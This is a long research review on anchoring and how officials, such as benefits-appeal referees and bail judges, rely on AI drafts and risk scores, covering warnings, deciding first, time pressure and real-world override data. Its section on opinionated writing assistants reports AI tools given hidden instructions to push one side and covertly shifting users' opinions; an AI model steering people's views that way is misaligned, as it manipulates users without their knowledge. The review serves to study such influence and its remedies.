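The simplest remedy is to warn people about anchoring and trust them to correct for it. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) warned some participants that a number might influence them, but anchoring was still hard to avoid. Earlier studies had used informative anchors or asked people to consider the anchor as a possible answer. The paper's five studies found that a meaningless number could sway estimates without such a comparison, as long as people paid enough attention to it. That condition may explain why a number in a restaurant's name has so little effect.

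Referees who know that a draft influenced them can correct for it only if they also know which way it moved their judgment and how far. A referee who settles on 17 months after reading a draft that proposed 20 can work out the direction, because any pull towards 20 must have been upwards. But a referee who didn't choose a figure before reading the draft can't tell how far it moved them, and some of the movement may have come from a good argument in the draft. A referee who accepts the full 20 months doesn't even know the direction, because without the draft they might have chosen 12 or 28.

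Suppose a warning persuades every referee who sees this draft to subtract three months from the figure they would otherwise sign. One referee would have chosen 12 months unaided, but the draft pulled them to 17. With the warning they sign for 14, which is two months from their unaided judgment instead of five. A second referee would have chosen 17 with or without the draft and now also signs for 14, three months from a judgment that needed no correction. The two referees' total distance from their unaided judgments is still five months, but the warning has moved part of it from one claimant to the other.

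People may also decide that the warning doesn't apply to them. In Simmons and colleagues' experiment, most of the students who didn't know whether the true figure was above or below the anchor thought they had moved too far from it, so a general warning about anchoring would have contradicted their impression.

### Writing assistants with opinions

More recent tests of warnings use AI writing assistants, where the anchor is an opinion instead of a number. The first large experiment of this kind had no warning, but it shows the effect a warning would have to counter. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they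 paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good and to the other that it is bad.

The assistant shifted what people wrote by about half a standard deviation. Convenience explains part of this, since those who finished fastest shifted most, but people who spent four to six minutes on their post still shifted by about a third of a standard deviation. Opinions shifted less than the writing, by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone.

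Few participants noticed the slant. Ten percent of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 percent of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task, these answers also leaned towards the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations. If people's memory of their earlier opinion shifts along with the opinion, those who try to return to it after a warning will misremember what it was.

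A follow-up tested the warning directly. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University, with 2,582 participants. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those whose AI assistant suggested text in favour of the tests ended up almost half a point closer to that position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading a list of the AI's arguments before writing had a weaker effect, so new information can't account for the whole shift. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of people with the assistant who accepted none of its words.

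The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted any less than those of people who got no warning, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped." According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the warning resembled the disclaimers that chatbots already display, and about three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

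The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the warnings because its participants were spread across four topics and several groups. The warnings came before or after the task, and Williams-Ceci wonders whether they would work better next to each suggestion. Still, the result is consistent with what Wilson and colleagues found with numerical anchors.

Williams-Ceci offers three possible reasons for the shift, and two of them would explain why a warning about the AI is ineffective. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had just written, or inferred their opinions from it. In both cases their own text influenced them, and a warning about the assistant gives them no reason to distrust that text. The third is that the suggestions brought one side's arguments to mind, much as selective accessibility would predict. A referee who edits a draft for half an hour may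 likewise come to regard its reasoning as their own, in which case they would not think a banner at the top of the page saying that AI can be wrong applied to it.

### Warnings that say which way

Another kind of warning did reduce an AI's influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. Each participant discussed the belief with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

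Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. A second read that AI models have biases, which their makers try to correct. The other two groups read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the political party the participants opposed. One of these groups also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced the drop by 23 and 28 percent. Both reduced it significantly more than the warning that gave no direction.

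This suggests that people resist an influence better when they know which way it is likely to move them. But the partisan warnings also named an opponent, which gave people a motive to resist. After the stronger warning, they wrote and argued more. They had also stated their opinion minutes earlier, so they knew where they had started, and ChatGPT openly argued against that opinion. People using an autocomplete tool have none of these advantages, and people reviewing a draft ruling have few.

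An agency could warn referees which way its drafts tend to err, without bringing in politics. If its audits showed that the tool proposed bars that were too long for part-time workers, it could say so on those drafts. This would tell referees more than a general caution, and Simmons and colleagues' results suggest that it would also make extra effort more useful, because referees would know which way to adjust. However, none of these studies tested such a warning on people reviewing drafts.

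The stronger warning also kept some people from correcting a mistaken belief, because ChatGPT was defending the view of most economists. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 34 percent abandoned it completely without a warning, compared with 22 percent after the stronger warning. The warning also lowered people's trust in AI generally and their willingness to use it for such discussions again. If an agency printed a similar warning on every draft, referees would probably discount sound drafts as well as faulty ones.

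### Paying for accuracy and arguing the other side

Paying people for accuracy makes sense if they know how to do better but lack motivation. Among the studies pooled in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, those with incentives tended to show weaker anchoring, but experiments that varied payment directly give less support for paying people. Payment made no difference in the 1974 experiment and no clear difference to the crowdworkers who checked emissions figures. It helped Simmons and colleagues' students only when they knew which way to adjust.

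Paying referees for accuracy would also require a way to measure it, and there is no established correct length for a bar. If the agency counted a ruling as accurate whenever a second official who had read the same draft approved the ruling, the agency would be rewarding referees for signing the draft.

Unlike an incentive, asking people to argue against an anchor gives them a specific task. The idea comes from selective accessibility, the theory that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. If so, deliberately looking for facts that don't fit should partly offset the effect. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this on German car experts, who valued a used car after hearing a high or a low price for it. The gap between the high-price and low-price groups' valuations was much smaller among experts who first had to give reasons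 against the price they had heard than among those who didn't.

The later failures to replicate key evidence for selective accessibility weaken the explanation more than the case for the remedy. A referee who has to name one piece of evidence in the file against a 20-month bar will look for it, and may find the note about the phone call. That would be useful whether or not the draft had first made the referee think of the payslips. The instruction is also more specific than a warning, since it gives the referee a task and lets the size of any correction depend on the evidence the referee finds.

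Reviewers who must argue against every draft will sometimes talk themselves out of a correct one. The car study couldn't measure that loss because its prices were deliberately high or low. Arguing against a draft also requires the reviewer to think of an alternative. In a 2026 experiment with novice data analysts, only six of 48 named a specific different method when researchers asked what they would try next, and ten more said vaguely that they would adjust something. One participant wanted to try other approaches but couldn't say which.

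### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

Experiments on whether deciding before seeing the draft reduces anchoring have had mixed results. It seems likely to help, because a reviewer who decides first has an opinion to compare with the draft. According to Science News, Naaman himself turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing Away from Representative Advice*, compared two orders in five studies. Some people made an estimate, saw the advice and then revised, while others saw the advice before forming an opinion. When the advice was near the middle of what people would guess unaided, those who saw it first were less likely to give answers close to it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if early advice simply anchored people.

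The likely reason is that agreement is reassuring, as it was for the referee who had 19 months in mind and then read a draft of 20. Someone who sees 20 first has no estimate of their own to compare it with. Rader and colleagues found that people who saw the advice first thought less of it and looked for more cues of their own. If drafts usually propose what most referees would have chosen anyway, deciding first could produce more final judgments close to the draft, and make referees more confident in them. Advice far from what referees would have guessed would rarely reassure them in this way.

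A person's own first estimate can also become an anchor. In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, Lee, Woo and colleagues asked people recruited from South Korean universities to rate the credit of companies, then showed them an AI's rating and let them revise their own. The AI was more accurate than the participants, who could earn extra money for good performance. Participants were more likely to revise when the AI's rating was further from theirs, but their first estimates remained strong anchors. They relied less on those estimates if they could also see the company's score from the previous year.

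A referee who has chosen 12 months could use the usual bar in comparable cases as a similar third reference point. It might help show whether 12 or 20 months is atypical, although it could itself become an anchor if this case differs from the usual ones.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others only after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong, but also when it was right. They found the AI less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make them take longer.

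Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 clinicians to diagnose written cases with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. In both groups, the AI then pointed out where its assessment differed from the clinician's. Clinicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. The AI alone scored 90 percent. Being drawn towards the answers of an AI this accurate does little harm on average, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of order when the AI is often wrong.

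Whether deciding first pays off therefore depends on how good the drafts are. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant benefits:

change in share of correct rulings = share of wrong drafts × extra rejections of wrong drafts − share of right drafts × extra rejections of right drafts

Suppose that deciding first makes referees reject 50 percent of wrong drafts instead of 30, and 10 percent of right drafts instead of 5. The rejection rate then rises by 20 percentage points for wrong drafts, four times the rise for right ones. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 appeals.

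| Drafts that are right | Extra errors caught | Extra good drafts rejected | Change in correct rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 45 | −25 |
| 80% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 70% | 60 | 35 | +25 |

Nevada aims for nine in ten rulings to be correct. At that level, the remedy in this example would make referees more independent but their rulings slightly worse overall. An agency might still choose it for appeals where the drafts are often wrong, or where wrongly refusing benefits does much more harm than wrongly granting them.

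Deciding first doesn't guarantee independence either. In Anthropic's trial, analysts who had already taken a position switched 60 percent of the time when the agent argued for the other option. Deciding first also adds the most work when the reviewer wouldn't otherwise have formed an opinion. A referee who has heard the appeal can write down a provisional outcome in a minute. But an official who approves rulings from the file alone would have to read the whole file before opening the draft, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

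### Screens that make reviewers think

An agency can also build the remedy into its software, so that nobody has to remember an instruction. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick acceptance of the AI's answer. In its experiment with 199 people, the AI's suggestion appeared only on request, only after a wait, or only after the person had made a first decision.

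These designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions more than simply explaining the AI's answer did. But people gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. An agency that introduced one of these designs could therefore expect complaints, and the referees who most needed help might improve the least.

Delay gives people a chance to think but no guidance on what to think about. Two studies from late 2026 tried to provide that guidance by showing users the choices an AI agent had made without being asked. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto built Sidecar, a side panel that follows an agent's work and lists the decisions the agent is making, along with other directions the user might explore. Sixteen employees of a large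 technology company made short videos or simple web tools, once with the panel and once without.

With Sidecar, participants agreed more strongly that they had considered alternatives they would not have thought of on their own (median rating 6 out of 7, compared with 4 without it). Six participants caught an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. Participants also found the work more demanding with Sidecar (median rating 5, compared with 2.5).

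The researchers also logged where participants spent their waiting time, and the share spent on other browser tabs fell from 35 percent without Sidecar to 13 percent with it. But they didn't measure whether participants ended up closer to the agent's choices, so the study is evidence about attention, not anchoring. Its interviews suggest which of the agent's choices to show. A designer who couldn't write code had no use for a note about an algorithm but wanted to know where the agent got its font. Several participants found it tiring to get suggestions too far ahead of the problem they were working on. A referee would likewise gain more from learning that the draft treats a phone call as insufficient notice than from a list of the documents the tool searched.

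In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) measured anchoring among 48 novice analysts at the University of Washington. Participants considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether the size of a fight between groups of capuchin monkeys affects the chance of winning. Each question had nine defensible analyses of the same data, with results that ranged from positive to negative. Participants gave their own estimate, looked at results described as AI-generated, and estimated again. On one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. On the other they saw three or all nine side by side, with the choices behind each.

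People gave the extreme result 0.28 less weight when they saw alternatives (uncertainty range 0.15 to 0.41), and their final estimates tended to be closer to the middle of the nine results. Seeing nine analyses instead of three made little further difference. People took a little over two minutes longer to review the alternatives and found it harder work, but two thirds preferred them to the single result.

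Part of this improvement is ordinary learning. People who see three results have better evidence than people who see one, and should give less weight to an extreme result. This hardly matters to an agency as long as decisions improve. It matters more in practice that the researchers chose the most misleading of the nine analyses for the single-result display, because an agent that happened to pick a middling one would leave much less to correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also excluded some implausibly large shifts, which they had not planned to do.

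Seeing the alternatives corrected people's final estimates but hardly made people less certain. The range of plausible answers they marked around their estimates was at most slightly wider after several results than after one, even though the results pointed in opposite directions.

A version for benefits appeals could list the two or three findings on which the draft depends and show what the ruling would be if each went the other way. For example, the draft might note that the bar would fall from 20 months to 8 if the phone call counted as a report. A referee who would never have thought to question that point would then see it on the screen with its consequence. In the Washington study, however, human experts wrote the alternatives. If the same tool writes both the draft and the list, the list may omit an option that the draft also missed, and a referee who sees three alternatives may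 be less inclined to look for a fourth.

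## Time pressure and mental load

Sidecar and the forced waits are meant to make reviewers think for longer, but agencies buy drafting tools to shorten the work. Nevada expects a referee to review a draft in 10 to 30 minutes. If moving away from a draft takes effort, referees with less time or attention should end up closer to it. A growing backlog would then give the drafts more influence over decisions, even if nobody intended that.

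### Which explanations predict an effect

Insufficient adjustment predicts it most directly. Röseler and colleagues turned the theory into a formula, which in simplified form is:

adjustment = step size × number of steps taken

A person adjusts step by step until time runs out or the answer seems satisfactory, whichever comes first. Suppose a referee starts from the draft's 20 months, takes off one month every two minutes and would be satisfied with 15. Reaching 15 takes ten minutes, so a six-minute limit would stop the referee at 17. But a 12-minute limit would change nothing, and neither would a six-minute limit if the referee sped up to one step a minute. An experiment can therefore find no effect of time pressure even if the theory is right.

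The resource-rational model also predicts that people will stop adjusting sooner when their time is worth more. Selective accessibility gives no clear prediction. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* contrasts adjustment, which takes effort, with the recall of facts that match the anchor, which is fairly automatic. A hurried referee would think of the payslips as readily as an unhurried one, but might have no time to look for the note about the phone call. Scale distortion gives no obvious reason to expect time pressure to have an effect, since 12 months looks lenient next to 20 however long the referee looks at it.

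Relying more on a suggestion can also be reasonable when time is short, because hurried people make worse estimates of their own, so a suggestion of the same quality deserves more weight. Greater reliance under time pressure would not by itself show that hurried reviewers adjust too little.

### Mental load and bare numbers

Time pressure and mental load limit the time and attention people can give to a judgment. Researchers usually create load with a second task, such as remembering a string of letters. According to *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, people go beyond the first plausible value only if they are able and willing to search for a better one. Load should make them less able, so someone who estimates when Washington became president by counting up from 1776 should settle for an earlier year while remembering eight letters than without the second task.

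That finding concerned anchors people generated themselves. It may not carry over to a draft, because a referee who can't tell which way to adjust may go back and forth, and interrupting the referee won't reliably leave their judgment closer to 20.

Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, ran three replications with 657 people. They found no evidence that cognitive load strengthened anchoring, whether participants or experimenters supplied the anchor, though they could have missed a small effect. Still, the original finding is now too uncertain to support a claim about distracted referees.

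Time limits have also done little to strengthen anchoring on bare numbers. In one of four studies, Röseler and colleagues used Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions with an anchor that was supposedly another participant's answer, and gave some people seven seconds to respond after it disappeared. These people took 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 for those without a limit, but anchored about as strongly. The researchers excluded 52 people who missed the deadline, and these may have been the ones who most wanted to keep adjusting. Across the four studies, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation between time pressure and anchoring runs from −0.05 to 0.09, which is consistent with a small effect but not a large one.

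Earlier results were mixed. Röseler and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yik and colleagues, in which time pressure strengthened anchoring when people inferred the feelings of characters in stories, and a 2022 study by Zong and Guo, in which it made no difference when people judged prices. In the experiments behind the resource-rational model, people did adjust less when time was costly, but Röseler and colleagues doubt whether those experiments measured anchoring in the usual sense.

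### Ten seconds or twenty-five

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known evidence that time helps people resist an AI's predictions. In the study, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using facts such as past failures, absences and hours of study. The workers practised on 15 students and learned the right answer each time. They then judged 36 more with an AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. Each time limit applied to a block of nine students, and the order of the blocks was random.

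In each block, the researchers reversed two of the AI's predictions. They picked students for whom the AI was right and moderately confident, so that a trained participant had a fair chance of noticing the error. Participants rejected 48 percent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. They disagreed with about 10 percent of the other predictions, whatever the time limit.

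If that pattern is right, extra time led people to reject more bad advice and no more of the rest, which is what an agency would want. But the evidence is thin. With 47 people and two reversed predictions per block, there were 94 decisions at each time limit, and the gap between 48 and 67 percent is about 18 decisions. Rastogi and colleagues report one test of the trend, with a confidence interval that implies 15 more seconds raise the rejection rate by anywhere from 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

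Collins, whose argument for trusting good suggestions began with this study, points out that the researchers did not register their analysis in advance and that another reasonable test might have given a different answer. He also suspects an error in the published chart, because 10 percent disagreement is so low. The numbers give his suspicion some support. The AI was right about 21 of the 36 students (58 percent). All eight reversed predictions were wrong, so seven of the other 28 must have been wrong too. Participants who could spot half of the reversed predictions in 10 seconds apparently accepted most of these seven. But those seven may have been harder to spot, since the AI had got them wrong on the same facts.

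The researchers told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate, the overstatement Collins objected to, and supported the claim by choosing practice cases on which it was true. The false figure can't explain the difference between 10 and 25 seconds, because participants heard it whatever their time limit. But it does affect how to describe what they did with the time. As Collins says, they may have adjusted away from the AI's answer, or accepted it by default unless they happened to find a clear reason not to. These two processes can't be told apart from a choice between pass and fail.

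A second experiment, with 479 people and 40 students to judge, also tested the effect of time. Participants again heard that the AI was 85 percent accurate, though its real accuracy was about 60 percent. They also saw three useful facts about each student that the AI lacked. Some groups got 25 seconds when the AI's prediction had low confidence and 10 seconds when it had high confidence.

| Group | Seconds per case when the AI was unsure | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong | Correct overall |
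|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, same time for every case | about 18 | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, time set at random | 10 or 25 | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, more time when it was unsure | 25 | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| As above, and told how sure the AI was | 25 | 43.8% | 61.9% |

When the AI's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, people with 25 seconds were barely more accurate than people with 18, although the trend in the first experiment would have predicted a gain of about seven points. They were also far less accurate than people who had 25 seconds and no AI, so extra time alone did not undo the AI's influence. Accuracy rose clearly only in the group that was also told how confident the AI was, and that information could have helped without any extra time.

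Where the AI was confident, the group with 10 seconds agreed with it 84 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent in the groups that had about 18 seconds on average. The theory predicts that people with less time would agree more. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that participants in the 10-second group had come to distrust the AI because they got longer limits only on cases where it was often wrong.

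Collins notes that across the groups, whatever made people follow the AI's wrong predictions less also made them follow its right ones less. The AI was about as accurate as the people, so the gains and losses cancelled out, and overall accuracy stayed within one percentage point.

### Pathologists with a countdown

Online workers have little at stake in a stranger's exam results, whereas the pathology experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues judged images of the kind they see at work. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images, both with and without the AI. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) first reported the experiment, and the 2026 paper adds the analysis of anchoring.

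| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong AI estimates | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Reliance here is a variant of weight of advice, limited to values from 0 to 1. The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 is statistically significant (p = 0.017) and is the clearest sign in this group of studies that hurried experts move closer to an AI's advice. The change is modest, the same size as the 0.06 drop in reliance for each step up a four-step scale of professional experience.

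The countdown did not make experts more likely to abandon a correct judgment after seeing the AI's estimate. This happened in about 7 percent of assessments, both with and without the countdown. Those assessments include images on which the AI was right, so the rate was higher when the AI was wrong. The researchers counted a judgment as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent tumour cells as the true value, the level a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing.

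When reviewers did follow a wrong draft, however, their errors were larger under the countdown. Suppose the correct bar on benefits is 8 months and the draft says 20. An unhurried referee signs for 14 and a hurried one for 18. An agency that counts how many rulings followed a wrong draft would count both and see no effect of time pressure, even though the hurried referee's claimant loses benefits for four more months.

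It is less certain that time pressure enlarged the pathologists' errors. The two averages differ by 8.4 points, with a standard error of about 6 if the 38 cases are independent, so chance could easily explain the gap. Rosbach and colleagues attribute the gap to greater reliance on the AI, but the average rise in reliance is too small to account for it. If the AI's estimate is 50 points from an expert's own, moving a further 6 percent of the way towards it changes the expert's answer by only 3 points. For their explanation to hold, reliance would need to have risen much more in these cases than it did in general.

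The extra reliance on the AI was not necessarily a mistake, because the experts' own estimates got worse under the countdown. If the AI's typical error had equalled that of an unhurried expert, the formula for combining estimates would have raised the best weight for the AI's estimate from 0.50 to 0.56, which is close to what the experts did.

The measure of reliance also has a weakness. It compares each final answer with an unaided estimate from two weeks earlier, regardless of the direction of the change, so an expert who ignored the AI but gave a different answer the second time would still score above zero. If hurried estimates vary more from one occasion to the next, as seems likely, the countdown could have raised the score without making anyone rely more on the AI.

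Rosbach and colleagues add that pressure in a clinic comes from the number of cases rather than from a clock on the screen. A referee with 40 files waiting is in a similar position. They also report that most earlier research linked automation bias to multitasking, but that it also occurs in single tasks, perhaps because some outputs are hard to check. A draft with a dozen findings to verify could overload even a referee who is working on nothing else.

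### When reading the suggestion takes time

People in a hurry may also ignore a suggestion, because reading it takes time they need for the case. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which time pressure increased dependence on an automated aid, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which it reduced reliance. One possible reason for such differences is that some suggestions take longer to use than others, compared with the evidence. A percentage next to an image takes a second to read and saves a difficult visual estimate, whereas a page of reasoning about a simple case may take longer to read than the case itself.

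When a suggestion appears also affects how much time it saves. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared showing people advice from the start with showing it after they had given a first answer. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice from the start were significantly faster and, in some conditions, just as accurate. Overreliance on the later advice rose marginally under pressure, though this probably depended on how rushed people were at each stage. Asking referees to decide before they see the draft may therefore burden them most, and protect them least from overrelying on it, when they are busiest.

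A pathologist who ignores an AI's percentage can type another one as quickly as copying it, but a referee who ignores a draft ruling has to write one from the file. That is the referee's slowest option, and signing the draft unread is the fastest, so time pressure could make referees adopt more drafts while reading them less.

None of these experiments used a full written draft, so this remains a prediction. An agency could test it by giving some randomly chosen referees fewer files a day and checking whether their rulings depend less on the drafts' recommendations.

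## What officials do with scores and drafts in real cases

Agencies' records show how often officials accept a system's proposals in real decisions, which most anchoring experiments don't cover. But a high acceptance rate doesn't show whether the proposals changed their decisions.

Suppose Nevada's referees sign 95 percent of drafts unchanged. They could be signing without reading and changing the other 5 percent almost at random, or deciding every appeal from the file and reaching the same conclusion as the draft 95 percent of the time. If a software fault reversed the recommendation to grant or refuse benefits in 100 drafts, referees who sign without reading would still sign about 95 of them, while those who decide from the file would sign only about 5.

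Researchers therefore look for events that change a proposal without changing the case. A technical fault can put the wrong score on a file. A score threshold can give nearly identical defendants different recommendations, and a rota can send similar cases to different judges by chance.

### Wrong scores on calls about children

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores most reports from 1 to 20. It uses government records to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the family again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", and a worker who wants to drop the report needs a supervisor's approval.

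The county later discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros for some facts about families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most of the scores workers saw were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

The tool did influence which reports the workers investigated. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after its launch, probably because the county investigates as many as its resources allow. But among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

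The workers sometimes overrode the tool, though. They dropped 34 percent of the reports that carried the mandatory label, and 43 percent of those that carried it by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. They were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high, and clearly did so only in the highest band. This may be because a caller can describe a danger that the score doesn't reflect, but can rarely prove that a family is safe.

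A corrected score is still a prediction, so decisions that match it may be wrong. Social workers' visits to the families provide another check. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services in more than half of the cases that should have scored higher, compared with 15 percent of the others.

These results don't show that the workers noticed the fault. Because of the zeros, the score left out part of a family's history, but the workers could still read that history in the county's records. If they weighed it as they always had, they would have investigated more of these families without suspecting that the score was wrong.

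De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers heard the call, had access to the records and had learned to decide without a score. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. If it had displayed the facts behind each score, workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the records. A draft ruling lists its reasons, so reviewers may likewise trust it and not open the records.

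### Adding a recommendation to a score

A score estimates how risky a case is, while a recommendation also proposes what to do about it. Agencies often introduce the two together, so their effects are hard to separate. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found an exception in Kentucky.

From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky used one checklist to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Court officers added up the points and could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge could override this by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

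Defendants with 13 and 14 points are much alike, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. Comparing them after the law took effect isn't enough, because judges also heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other. The same words had been in use before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier difference:

effect of recommendation = gap in lenient decisions at the threshold after the law − gap at the threshold before it

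The law also required officers to mention the risk level, which had been optional. After accounting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common among borderline defendants, although it gave judges no new information about them.

Judges still rejected many of the recommendations. The law recommended leniency in about 90 percent of cases, but before the law judges had been lenient in only 32 percent. Lenient decisions rose by about half among the defendants the law covered, which suggests that judges kept requiring money from roughly half of them.

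Albright thinks the recommendation reduced the blame judges risked. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. The results fit this explanation, but they don't rule out anchoring, because the study tested the explanation against the idea that recommendations only improve judges' predictions. A judge could anchor on "release" without changing any prediction. Some judges may also have felt they should respect the lawmakers' wishes.

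Errors in calculating sentencing guidelines provide a similar test because, unlike a prosecutor's demand, they have nothing to do with the crime. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl in which such errors changed the sentences judges gave. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Maryland judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

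Evidence from real decisions is also mixed on the selective adherence seen in one survey experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier work finding that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. In their own study of Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool differed by race in a way that would widen existing disparities.

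### Whether overrides improve decisions

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic U.S. city. For each defendant, the judges saw a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. Across 37,855 cases, they overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent overall.

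Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detain. But the displayed risk score also rose from 5 to 6 at that point, so this drop, unlike the Kentucky comparison, doesn't isolate the effect of the recommendation.

It is hard to tell whether overrides helped, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got round this by using the rota, which assigned similar defendants to each judge by chance. Some judges released more defendants than others, so the researchers could use the more lenient judges' results to estimate how often defendants below a given score would miss court or be arrested again. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest scores.

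On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance than the other judges to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also became harsher on low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. An agency therefore can't identify its best reviewers by counting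 how often they change a draft.

These judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which rarely lasted five minutes. They had much less information of their own than Allegheny's call workers, which may explain why their overrides were less successful. The two studies also used different standards. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly compared decisions with a corrected score, while Angelova and colleagues looked at what defendants went on to do.

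Officials can also override a score to pursue an aim it doesn't measure. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines risk scores in Virginia sentencing. A 2019 version of the paper reported that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had other aims. The scores brought no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

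By law, the bail judges could consider only the risk of missed court dates and new crimes, so an override that increased both was a failure. A sentencing judge may also consider what an offender deserves, so a longer or shorter sentence can be right even if it doesn't improve public safety.

### Warrants that arrive almost ready to sign

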